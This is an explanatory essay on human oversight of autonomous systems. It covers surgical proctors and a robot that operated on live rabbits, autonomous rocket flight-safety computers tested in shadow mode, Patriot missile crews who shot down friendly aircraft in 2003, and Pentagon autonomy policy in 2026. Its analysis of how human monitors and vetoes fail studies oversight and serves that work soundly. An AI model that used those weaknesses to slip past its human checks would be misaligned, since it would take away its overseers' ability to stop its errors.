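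The two courts differ on when the tear happened. In Owens's account, the surgeon became aware of the tear and then converted to open surgery. In Melnick's, he gave up on the robot after several hours because he could not see well, then tore the rectum with his finger during the open operation. If Melnick's account is right, the robot did not make the tear, although the failed attempt had already added hours under anaesthesia.

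Taylor sued the surgeon, the surgeon's partner, their practice, the hospital and Intuitive. All but Intuitive settled, and a jury found that the company had not been negligent in warning or instructing the surgeon. The Supreme Court threw out that verdict by six votes to three and ordered a new trial (Associated Press, 2017). It held that the maker of a dangerous medical device must warn the hospital that buys it as well as the surgeon who uses it, because the hospital needs the warnings to design its credentialing. Owens observed that an aircraft maker doesn't give the manual only to the pilots. The court also held that strict liability governs claims of inadequate warning, so a patient doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless.

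In her dissent, Justice Madsen agreed with both points. But she argued that Intuitive owed the duty to the hospital, so the Taylors, who had already settled with the hospital, could not sue for a breach.

The court didn't decide that two proctored operations were too few, and it thought a new jury could treat the surgeon's negligence as the real cause. The more telling failure is that the surgeon lost his proctor and took on a difficult case in the same operation. Intuitive had planned a sensible intermediate stage, in which he would work without a proctor but only on easy patients. However, its limits were only advice, and the surgeon chose his own patients. A hospital could have prevented this by writing limits on patients' body mass index and surgical history into his provisional privileges and having someone other than the surgeon check them when the operation was booked.

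### What a proctor may do

A proctor's authority is much less clear than an instructor pilot's. *The case for standardising robotic curriculum globally* distinguishes a preceptor, who is responsible for the patient and can complete the whole operation, from a proctor, who assesses the surgeon but does not operate. In practice, people mix up the two roles.

*Scaling robotic surgery* (Harji, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) reports a focus group with ten proctors in bowel surgery from the UK and Ireland. Two said they operated jointly with the surgeon to illustrate points, five gave advice but would take the console to deal with a problem, and three only advised. But when a surgeon could not complete a difficult step, the proctors felt that doing it themselves was beyond their remit, and they would urge the surgeon to convert to open or keyhole surgery instead. One said this had taken a while to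 accept, and another said that "keeping hands off is very difficult for me".

The manufacturers choose and pay these proctors. The proctors mostly liked the arrangement, but one described pressure to open five or six instruments during an operation to promote them. Proctors have no say in which surgeons enter training, and sometimes they find the chosen surgeon unsuitable. They then have to sign the surgeon off after one to five cases, which may all be different procedures. If a proctor refuses, it delays a customer of the company that pays the proctor. Harji and colleagues don't report any proctor giving in to this pressure, but the arrangement is poorly suited to independent judgement. Three of the ten proctors had never taken a course in training others.

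The proctors also didn't know their legal position and had no official body to ask. Counsel's *robotics the future of surgery* reports that the Royal College of Surgeons acknowledged that few regulatory requirements apply to innovative surgery, but issued no formal guidelines in direct response to a coroner's concerns.

A Californian appeals court considered the proctor's duty in 1985, before surgical robots were in general use. Two hospitals had asked an orthopaedic surgeon to observe ten operations by an applicant for staff privileges and report on them. A patient who alleged that she was injured in two of the operations sued the observing surgeon for failing to intervene. In *Clarke v. Hoek*, Justice Scott (1985) held that he owed her no duty of care. He had agreed with the hospitals to observe and report, had never met her, was not paid and stood outside the sterile area.

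The patient's medical experts had argued that any proctor must ensure the patient receives proper treatment and step in if the surgery falls below standard. Most patients would surely expect this of an expert watching their operation. With a new robot, the proctor may also be the only person in the room who can recognise a mistake in its use.

The court gave several reasons against such a duty. A proctor who intervened might have infected the patient, and operating on her without her consent would have been battery. Proctors were unpaid volunteers, and fear of lawsuits would discourage them from serving and make their reports less frank. *Liability Exposure for Surgical Robotics Instructors* also raises the concern that liability could reduce the supply of proctors, and the British and Irish proctors already describe themselves as scarce.

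Some of these reasons are weaker in robotic surgery. A proctor can take over at a console without touching the sterile area, and the proctors in the focus group were paid. Consent is easy to obtain beforehand, though none of the ten proctors said they took part in a consent discussion about their role. A court might therefore treat a paid proctor who handles the controls differently from the volunteer in California.

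The position in *Clarke* also discourages proctors from intervening, because they may be liable if they step in but not if they do nothing. Physician's Weekly therefore advises proctors who want to avoid liability not to meet or examine the patient beforehand, scrub in or accept payment. A proctor who follows this advice is less likely to learn before the operation about a risk factor such as a body mass index of 39.

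A narrower duty would avoid most of the objections. The proctor could have a duty to speak up about a serious danger and the authority to order a conversion to open surgery, much as either pilot should be able to call a go-around. The surgeon would still operate, and the patient would consent to the arrangement in advance. It would not prevent injuries that happen in an instant, such as a cut, because no one can convert to open surgery in time.

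### Robots that operate by themselves

Since 2022, researchers have also put robots in the trainee's position. In January of that year, a robot operated on a pig "free from human control", according to Counsel, though that description is generous. Yee and colleagues credit the STAR research programme with autonomy in one task in live animals, joining two ends of bowel, which relied on hand-engineered planning software and markers.

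Newer systems learn from examples. *SurgVIL* (2026) describes how SRT-H, published in 2025, learned da Vinci tasks by imitating recorded movements. SRT-H was tested on tissue outside a living body. In 2025, another group trained software in simulation and then used it in a live animal to do three of an assistant's jobs: holding tissue aside, picking up gauze and placing clips. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) describes a robot that helps a surgeon by following the suture during stitching.

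In a preprint of September 2026, Yee and colleagues reported that a robot had removed the appendix from live rabbits. They fitted sensors to a surgeon's ordinary keyhole instruments and trained a neural network to reproduce the recorded movements. They compared 31 designs in simulation, ran the best one on a rabbit cadaver, retrained it on 849 recordings from four live rabbits, and let it operate on four other live rabbits in a single day.

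The simulations gave reason for caution about shadow mode. A common test of such a network measures how closely its proposed movements match the surgeon's in recordings it hasn't seen. As the team allowed more of the network's image-processing layers to adapt during training, the average error on this test fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulated operations in which an instrument strayed dangerously from its entry point rose from 6% to 69%. Each design had only 16 runs, but the difference is far too large to be chance. Recordings can't show where the network's own movements would have led, and in an operation a small error can lead to a view the network has never seen.

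In the live rabbits, the surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control, pressed a key to indicate the phase of the operation, and could take control back at any moment. The keypress was necessary because the software meant to recognise the phase matched the surgeon's judgement only 24.6% of the time. The robot completed the appendectomy in three of the four animals and was in control for 34, 17 and 15 seconds. It made the cut by electrosurgery, which heats tissue with a high-frequency current. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

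In the fourth, an automatic limit on the robot's joints stopped it at the handover, and the surgeon finished by hand. Automatic limits are essential because a human may react too slowly. The controller allowed the instruments to move at up to 50 millimetres a second, so one could travel 25 millimetres in the half second a surgeon might need to react to a sudden wrong movement. The system was set to abort if an instrument strained its entry point by more than 5 millimetres. The strain never exceeded 0.84 millimetres under the network's control, and every breach of the limit that day happened while a human was steering remotely.

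The rabbit operations belong early in the stage of live action under an observer. On the Taiwanese scale they fall between 2a and 2b, because the robot moved the instruments alone but depended on the surgeon to tell it where it was in the operation. Yee and colleagues don't claim full autonomy. Three successes in four attempts, on one day and for about a minute in total, would not justify moving to a higher level even in rabbits.

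## Rocket launches: the officer who can destroy the vehicle, and the computer that replaced him

A range safety officer has two things that the surgical proctors lacked: independence from the company they supervise and undisputed authority to stop the work. The officer works for the launch range, the site a rocket flies from, and can destroy a rocket that endangers people on the ground. In the launch organisation set out in SpaceX’s *Falcon User’s Guide*, the chief engineer, mission manager and launch director belong to SpaceX, but the flight control officer belongs to the range. The people who most want the mission to succeed therefore don't decide whether to end it. (Titles vary, and some ranges split the job between two or more people.)

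Since 2017, computers on board have made this decision on many American launches, with no person involved.

### How the officer decides

The officer enforces a cautious rule that safety analysts work out before launch, without time pressure. The analysts draw destruct lines on a map to mark how far a rocket may stray towards places where its debris could hurt someone. They leave room for the time a command takes and for the spread of the wreckage. Some lines have gates, openings through which a rocket that is performing well may pass. A review by the National Academies found that the range at Cape Canaveral based the distant lines and gates on a policy of avoiding inhabited land wherever possible, rather than deriving them directly from its accepted risk limits, such as 30 expected casualties per million launches.

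NASA human-factors specialists watched launches and training at Wallops, NASA's own range in Virginia. Their paper, *Human Systems Integration (HSI) for Safety-Critical Range Operations at Wallops Flight Facility* (Null, Daiker and colleagues, 2019), describes the two displays that matter most after lift-off. One shows the rocket's position, and the other shows its instantaneous impact point, which is where it would come down if its thrust stopped at that moment. The officers compare both with the planned path and the destruct lines. They also have radar, data sent by the rocket, live video of the pad and reports from observers outside. They must destroy the rocket if the impact point crosses a destruct line or if the rocket's track on the position display becomes parallel to one.

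To destroy the vehicle, officers send one command to arm the explosive charges and a second to set them off. According to Phipps, in *30th safety personnel prove integral to automated system's integration*, an Air Force account, this disperses the propellant, ends the thrust and keeps the debris within a controlled area.

When the tracking data disappear, the officers watch a countdown known as Green Time. If it runs out before the data return, they destroy the rocket, even though nobody has seen it malfunction.

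Null and colleagues report that these decisions often have to come within seconds. A simplified calculation shows why. Ignoring the air, the curve of the Earth and the height already gained, a rocket climbing at 45 degrees with speed v would land at a distance of

v² / g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. If the rocket's speed is growing at a rate a, that distance grows at

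2 × v × a / g

When a rocket is travelling at 1,000 metres a second and gaining 20 metres a second every second, its impact point is about 100 km away and moves at about 4.1 km a second, four times as fast as the rocket. If the impact point is heading for a destruct line 20 km further on, it will get there in just under five seconds. Any decision to destroy the rocket must be made and carried out in that time, unless the line allows for some delay.

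### Training and working conditions

Officers see few real failures, so they practise on simulated ones. The 2008 text of the Code of Federal Regulations required flight safety crews to complete a certification programme before each launch, including simulated launches in which systems fail. Before an Antares rocket flew from Wallops in November 2018, the crew spent three days on simulations, including one in which the rocket steered abnormally. At Cape Canaveral, officers train every month. A trainee there may also work in a supporting post at a live launch, beside certified officers, so the observers are themselves authorised in stages.

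Staying attentive is easier in this job than in most kinds of monitoring, because a flight to orbit typically lasts only about ten minutes and everyone in the room knows it is dangerous. Unlike the instructor on flight 214, the officer also takes no part in the flying.

At Wallops, though, the officers had other duties. Management had removed an assistant's post, so the range safety officer also had to call out events during the flight. The officer had to switch to the impact-point display by hand during the flight, on a keyboard that was out of line with the seat. Crew members could be listening to as many as 24 voice channels. The two officers most involved in a destruct decision sat at opposite ends of the console and couldn't easily see each other's screens, because managers wanted them to talk over the recorded network. Most users also doubted the accuracy of the map.

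Null and colleagues also found differences between crews. In the Wallops simulations, the division of duties changed depending on who was on duty. Cape Canaveral used scripted phrases to prevent misunderstandings, but officers at Vandenberg, the range in California, said that communication still went wrong during abnormal launches despite what they considered robust training. These findings show how much the safeguard depended on staffing and furniture, though they don't show that any officer made a wrong decision.

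### When officers have used the command

On 28 January 1986, the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, and its two solid-fuel boosters flew on out of control. The range safety officer destroyed them about 37 seconds later. A solid-fuel motor cannot be shut down once it is burning, so the officer's command set off charges that, according to NASA's *Reliability Considerations for Launch Vehicle Command Destruct Systems*, cut open each booster's casing along 70% of its length. The same officer could have destroyed a Shuttle with its crew still alive, which is a severe test of an observer's willingness to act. Universe Today's *Shuttle Launch Controllers Prepared to Press “Self Destruct” Button* calls the officer's job the worst in NASA.

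In June 2015, a Falcon 9 carrying supplies to the International Space Station broke up in flight. RocketSTEM's *Behind the scenes of launch control* reports that officers sent the destruct command 70 seconds later, in case anything still in the air could hurt someone. It quotes an Air Force statement that they followed its procedures.

In both cases the vehicle had already broken up, so there was nothing left to save. The decision to destroy Firefly's first Alpha rocket, launched from Vandenberg in September 2021, required more judgement. One of its four engines shut down soon after lift-off, but the rocket kept climbing for more than two minutes before it tumbled, and the range destroyed it only after that. Waiting was reasonable because a weak rocket that stays inside its limits is a problem for the company but not yet for the public.

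The three cases show that officers will use the command, but three is far too few to estimate the share of dangerous flights that officers stop in time. Location also explains some of the safety record, because most launch sites are on coasts and the rockets head out to sea, so many failures would hurt nobody even if no officer were watching.

### An Ariane 5 that nobody stopped

On 25 January 2018, an Ariane 5 carrying two satellites left French Guiana 20 degrees too far south. Technicians normally align the rocket's navigation units to a heading of 90 degrees, but this mission needed 70. According to ESA's *Action plan approved for next Ariane 5 launches* (2018), someone used 90 by mistake. The guidance system worked correctly but steered towards the wrong target, so the rocket was off course from the first seconds.

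The standard quality checks had missed the error. ESA said that the simulator test before each launch left out a few parameters because of their nature, and promised better end-to-end checks, particularly of those parameters.

Seradata's *Arianespace knows cause of Ariane 5 flight deviation* (2018) reports that during the flight, a display from CNES, the French space agency, showed the rocket veering south of its planned track. The rocket passed close to the town of Kourou, and nobody tried to destroy it. Contact ended 9 minutes and 26 seconds into the flight, according to the launch company, Arianespace (2018). The tracking stations further along the route were pointing the wrong way, and for most of the flight no one knew where the rocket was. It reached orbit, but the orbit was badly tilted, and the satellites used their own engines to correct it.

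In an exchange recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Fiabilité du lanceur Ariane*, a member of the French parliament claimed that the rocket had flown over Kourou. The research minister, Frédérique Vidal, denied this but accepted that it had come closer than on earlier launches. She argued that it had never endangered local people because it was working perfectly. This is a poor argument, because range limits are meant to protect people if a rocket fails, and a rocket that has worked so far can fail at any moment. Despite her assurance, the ministry and CNES began a review of safety measures.

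Neither the minister nor the statements by ESA and Arianespace explain whether the rocket crossed a safety limit or why the range let it continue. The limits may have allowed the path it took, or the officer may have seen a healthy rocket leaving the coast and judged that destroying it near a town would be more dangerous than letting it go. The officer's decision could well have been right in that second case, but it would mean the limit was less fixed than it looked.

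### Handing the decision to a computer

An autonomous flight safety system is a computer on the rocket that checks the flight against rules loaded before launch and sets off the charges if the rocket breaks them. It takes over the work of the ground officer, the tracking displays and the radio link that carries the command. Several American systems build on shared software, the Core Autonomous Safety Software, which evaluates the rules and recommends an action to the rocket's safety system.

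SpaceX tested such systems in shadow mode. Phipps quotes a range safety engineer who says the systems had flown on various rockets "only as a ride along", with no control over the charges, and that SpaceX flew several versions to refine the design. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, also used the term "shadow mode" for these flights, according to DSIAC, a US defence information centre. For each test flight, range safety staff prepared a file of mission rules and afterwards analysed what the computer had recorded. Phipps refers to "multiple" test flights but gives no number. Another company, Rocket Lab, flew four times with both a ground-controlled and an autonomous system before its first fully autonomous flight in December 2019, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia.

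Four flights prove little, because even if the computer raised no false alarm on any of them, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 53% by the full formula behind the rule of three. A normal flight also tests only for false alarms. A flight can show whether the computer would destroy a failing rocket only if the rocket fails, and if one launch in 30 fails, there is a 71% chance that ten shadow flights will include no failure. Engineers therefore have to rely on simulation, with its usual limits, for the more important half of the evidence.

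A Falcon 9 carrying supplies to the space station lifted off from Kennedy Space Center on 19 February 2017. It was the first launch at either of the Air Force's main ranges to rely on an autonomous system, according to the 45th Space Wing's *45th SW supports SpaceX’s CRS-10 launch*. The Wing says the change took flight control staff and their equipment out of the control centre. If that was literally so, the computer went from no authority to full authority without first acting under a human observer. Such a stage would have been of limited use anyway, because an officer could add a destruct command that the computer had failed to give but could hardly cancel a wrong one in time.

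Null and colleagues reported in 2019 that the Air Force had ordered Cape Canaveral and Vandenberg to move to autonomous systems in 2022. The order didn't apply to Wallops or to other military ranges such as Eglin in Florida, which planned to continue with human officers. But Wallops expected to have to support both kinds of launch, since some of its customers would bring autonomous systems.

### Starship's late break-up

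On 20 April 2023, SpaceX launched the complete Starship, a very large rocket, for the first time, from Boca Chica in Texas. The rocket left its planned path, and the autonomous system issued the destruct command. The FAA (2023) said in a letter to the company that there was "an unexpected delay" before Starship broke up. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the delay lasted nearly a minute, according to Fortune (2023).

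The computer had worked, and the weakness was in what happened after it sent the command. A human officer who sent the same command to the same charges would presumably have waited just as long. A minute is about twelve times the total time available in the impact-point example above. Starship was over the sea with its fuel running down, so the delay did not harm the public, but it shows that an authority has to test the whole sequence, up to the point where the rocket stops being dangerous.

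SpaceX's investigation listed 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the autonomous system. The company said it had upgraded the system and, as SpaceNews reported, made it more reliable. The FAA had licensed only one launch, so before another, SpaceX had to apply for a change to the licence and show that it had carried out the corrective actions. The next launch therefore depended on evidence from the last one, even though no person had authority over the rocket in flight.

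### Whether a person should have stayed

Speed is the strongest argument for the computer. An officer has to read a display, understand it and press a button, and the signal then has to reach a rocket that may be hundreds of kilometres away. A computer on board applies the rule almost at once, without needing a tracking station pointed in the right direction. It also applies the rule the same way whoever is on duty.

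The autonomous system also brings considerable savings. According to the 45th Space Wing's *Air Force Eastern Range innovates, expedites access to space*, launches that use it no longer need certain backup power supplies, ground software and test equipment. But an Air Force officer quoted there says the ranges won't get the full savings until every rocket uses it, because they have to maintain the old system until then. This gives ranges a financial reason to require automation even from companies that would prefer an officer. As fewer launches use officers, those who remain will also get less practice.

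Jacob Keller, Martijn IJtsma and Elizabeth Newton are more cautious. They interviewed mission controllers, regulators and engineers, and Ohio State University's *Journal of Space Safety Engineering Publications* lists the four assumptions they found behind these systems: that the system is fully autonomous, that the safety analysis before launch was exhaustive, that the system will respond appropriately to the world, and that software can capture an experienced officer's expertise. If any of these is false, the computer may fail to destroy a dangerous rocket, or may destroy a healthy one, which nobody can undo.

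The assumption about exhaustive analysis looks the weakest. An officer can notice that a display makes no sense and check it against the video or a colleague's screen, while a computer has only its sensors and rules. But an officer with five seconds has little chance to use that advantage and mostly enforces the same lines that the computer would. The Ariane launch is the best example of a case that left time for judgement, and it can support either side. With the right limits loaded and a satellite navigation receiver, a computer could have detected the wrong heading and destroyed the rocket if it crossed a limit. But that might have dropped a working rocket's wreckage near Kourou, and letting the rocket go turned out to harm no one.

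On balance, the case for the computer is stronger here than in most jobs. The rule is simple enough to write down, the time is often too short for a person to act, and destroying a rocket over an empty sea is usually safe. Safety is the condition John McDermid set for an automatic off switch, and it is less clearly met when the rocket carries people or flies close to a town.

Automation has also moved human error to an earlier stage, when someone draws the limits and prepares the file of rules for each flight. The Ariane mistake was of this kind. An ordinary value was used in place of an unusual one, and the checks failed to catch it. A range can guard against such mistakes by having a second person derive the limits independently. It can then run the final file, as loaded on the rocket, through a simulated launch that goes 20 degrees off course, and see whether the computer gives the command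 to destroy the rocket.

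## Patriot missile crews in 2003 and the review of autonomous weapons

A range safety officer who is unsure about a rocket over the sea can usually destroy it without hurting anyone. An air-defence crew has no option that safe, because holding fire may let an enemy missile through and firing may kill a friendly pilot. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system faced this choice with a computer that classified targets and could fire by itself. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage. Patriots also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

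### How a battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station in a van. The radar tracks each object in range, and the computer classifies it as, for example, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The classification is based on the object's flight profile and other characteristics, including whether it answers an electronic challenge called identification friend or foe (IFF). A friendly aircraft with working equipment replies with a code. The operators see the classification as a symbol on a screen. They are supposed to combine it with information from other sources, apply the rules of engagement and decide whether the target is hostile.

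*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only after an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, operators watch, and the battery fires unless they stop it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

John Hawley is a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely. The Army introduced Patriot in 1984 with guidance that crews should not use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles move too fast for people to control each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi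 Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War.

Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, but no crew shot one down, and the Army left the war very confident in the system. Based on that one short war, it then relied more on automatic mode while reducing its crews' training and experience. In effect, this gave the machine wider permission and weakened its human observers.

### The Tornado

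The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British Board of Inquiry's findings on a Patriot crew that fired on an RAF Tornado in the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time. As the Tornado began its descent to its base in Kuwait, its flight profile met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them, challenged it, received no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

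The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide. The board thought the criteria should have been based on the known threat from Iraq.

The IFF check failed on both sides. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit didn't display. The battery could send challenges in an encrypted mode, but it hadn't loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado. Without one, the crew had little information beyond what came from the system whose classification they were supposed to check.

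The board says the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives the time as less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, but the board's is probably more reliable, because it investigated this shooting and had witness statements and the Tornado's data recorder.

The difference matters because the board also found that if the crew had delayed, the aircraft's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. A crew has some room to delay with a minute to decide, but hardly any with ten seconds. The Army, however, trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their exercises had dealt with generic threats rather than recognising false alarms. A crew who believed a missile was about to hit them also had an obvious reason not to wait.

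### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, units put their launchers on standby but left the computers in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

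There was no ballistic missile to hit, so when the interceptor switched on its own seeker near the end of its flight, it detected the F/A-18 instead.

The director either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, and he doubted that the launch crew knew for certain that they had fired at an aircraft.

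The crew that shot down the Tornado wrongly decided to fire, so a rule that a person must approve every shot would not have stopped them. Such a rule would have prevented the second shooting, at least as it happened, because nobody decided to fire.

The airspace made errors of this kind likely. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the campaign, against nine ballistic missile engagements. A computer that mistook one friendly sortie in 1,000 for a missile would have raised 41 false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so 82% of its alarms would have been false. Patriot did far better, shooting down two friendly aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties, but those two still made up 18% of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units. By the rule of three, the Army would have needed about 60,000 friendly flights without such an error to show in advance that the rate was below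 one in 20,000.

### Why a veto may not give control

American air-defence systems had to operate under "positive human control" long before 2003, but Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined the phrase. In his experience, developers and commanders considered the requirement met even with little more than "a warm body" at the console.

Hawley argues that a veto is useful only if the operator can notice a rare error after hours in which nothing has happened, then quickly work out what is going on in airspace the computer has been managing. The operator must also know the computer's weaknesses well enough to judge whether this is one of them. The general who asked for Hawley's investigation described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Automation makes all of this harder because it gives operators less practice, and laboratory studies of trust in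 automation support this view. Patriot's automatic mode also offered few ways to influence an engagement short of stopping it. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, and he is no longer sure what adequate training for this job would be.

Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he isn't a neutral witness. But the British board and the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained crews to trust the system. His argument is less convincing as a general claim that people cannot supervise such weapons, because both crews lacked things the Army could have given them, such as IFF codes, working communications, practice with false alarms and a clear indication that "ready" meant "fire".

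Some of the proposed remedies were meant to improve identification and so reduce the machine's own errors, p in the earlier formula. The British board's reviewing commander wanted every aircraft to test its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board wanted safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. It called the performance of the encrypted IFF mode very poor and was puzzled that nobody had fixed a fault already familiar from exercises. Other remedies were meant to raise d, the share of errors the crew catches, through training. The Board's full report, which Hawley quotes, recommended practice on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". It also called for more operator control over each engagement, which would make the default less automatic.

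### What changed afterwards

The US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, made the quickest change. After the second shooting, it withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each shot. They fired no more missiles in the campaign, but no more ballistic missiles came either, so nobody learned whether permission would have arrived in time. Hawley thinks it often wouldn't have, and says the order effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

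The Army added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), also by Hawley, describes it as a step back from full automation. The setting does what commanders had tried to do with standby, without the danger that an order to get ready will launch a missile. Instructors also began to include incidents like those of 2003 in training and to teach crews how to question the computer's classifications.

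In a 2006 test of new software and a new command post, crews still shot down friendly aircraft in the exercise, and the conditions that lead to such errors were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley. The crews in that test were poorly prepared, so the results may understate what the new equipment could do. By 2011, the Pentagon's director of operational testing had reported that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. He doesn't give error rates, so it is hard to tell how much the changes helped.

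Training proved harder to change than equipment. Hawley's team ran a demonstration course built around repeated practice on difficult cases, with good results. Units could then get the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important, and kept moving operators to other jobs before they became proficient.

### Directive 3000.09

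The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator can override, so it covers a Patriot battery in automatic mode. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

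Under the directive, senior officials must review and approve an autonomous weapon at two stages. The first comes before formal development begins, when the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff consider the design, the plans for testing and a preliminary legal review. The second comes before the armed forces field the weapon, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the under secretary for research and engineering.

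By then the weapon must have worked in realistic tests against an adversary who takes countermeasures. Trained operators must be able to understand its displays and switch its functions on and off, and the training and doctrine must be ready. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or prompt an operator for input. The directive doesn't require a period of limited live use between testing and fielding, like the one trainee pilots go through.

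These requirements cover much of what went wrong in 2003. However, many weapons don't need the senior review. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons and supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against very fast or massed attacks. Patriot would probably qualify for this exemption when it defends a base. It would still have to meet the ordinary requirements for design, testing and training, but the three officials wouldn't have to approve it. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need.

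All these weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a paper for United Nations talks in 2018, the US government explained that this requires broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation. An officer who switches a battery to automatic mode after considering the risks could therefore satisfy the directive even if nobody approves each shot. This flexibility allows the rule to cover very different weapons, but it also makes it hard to show that anyone has broken it.

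### The disputes of 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews of it. The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), thought the order could signal a major change in policy. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest update and complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

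The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says that under the new text, a human initiates actions in current systems. For the future, the doctrine envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and it adds that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. Moving from human initiation to human monitoring resembles switching a Patriot from semi-automatic to automatic. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. The reply and the doctrine can both be true, since the official was describing the present and the doctrine's chapter is about the future.

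The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was partly about who may set such limits. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose and objected to a supplier deciding what the armed forces may do, and it then blacklisted the company as a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 allows fully autonomous weapons after review, whereas Anthropic's terms ruled them out.

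The government has been winning the dispute so far. The June memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring. Small Wars Journal (2026) adds that contracts must prevent suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval. By 1 October, an appeals court had upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

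The Pentagon is trying to field autonomous weapons faster. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The office in charge must also try out a way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. In December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the project's leaders had set early deadlines.

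A separate memo on defences against drones, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a weapon. It allows temporary approvals when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. A temporary approval can be a sensible stage if someone collects evidence before it expires. The memo also bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Patriot's automatic mode, whose logic had suited the earlier Safeguard missile defence system, shows how much depends on what counts as the same use.

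### When an engagement lasts seconds

Supporters of requiring a human decision can cite the F/A-18 shootdown. If the battery had needed consent to fire, the director's order would only have readied the launchers, and he or the crew would have had another chance to question the track. Holding fire was also a reasonable default, because there were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile. Even the crew that shot down the Tornado had some time to decide, if the British figure is right.

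Critics reply that consent soon becomes a reflex when people have only seconds to decide and see only what the computer shows them. Requiring consent can also be dangerous. If eight missiles arrive within a minute and an operator needs 15 seconds to judge each one, the operator can judge only four, and the battery doesn't fire at the rest. Hawley himself accepts near-autonomous operation against such mass attacks, and warns that operators who trust the machine too little can also cause failures.

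Human control does not prevent misidentification either. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence operators, examines the Patriot shootings and the destruction of three airliners: Iran Air 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines 752 in 2020. People decided to fire on all three airliners.

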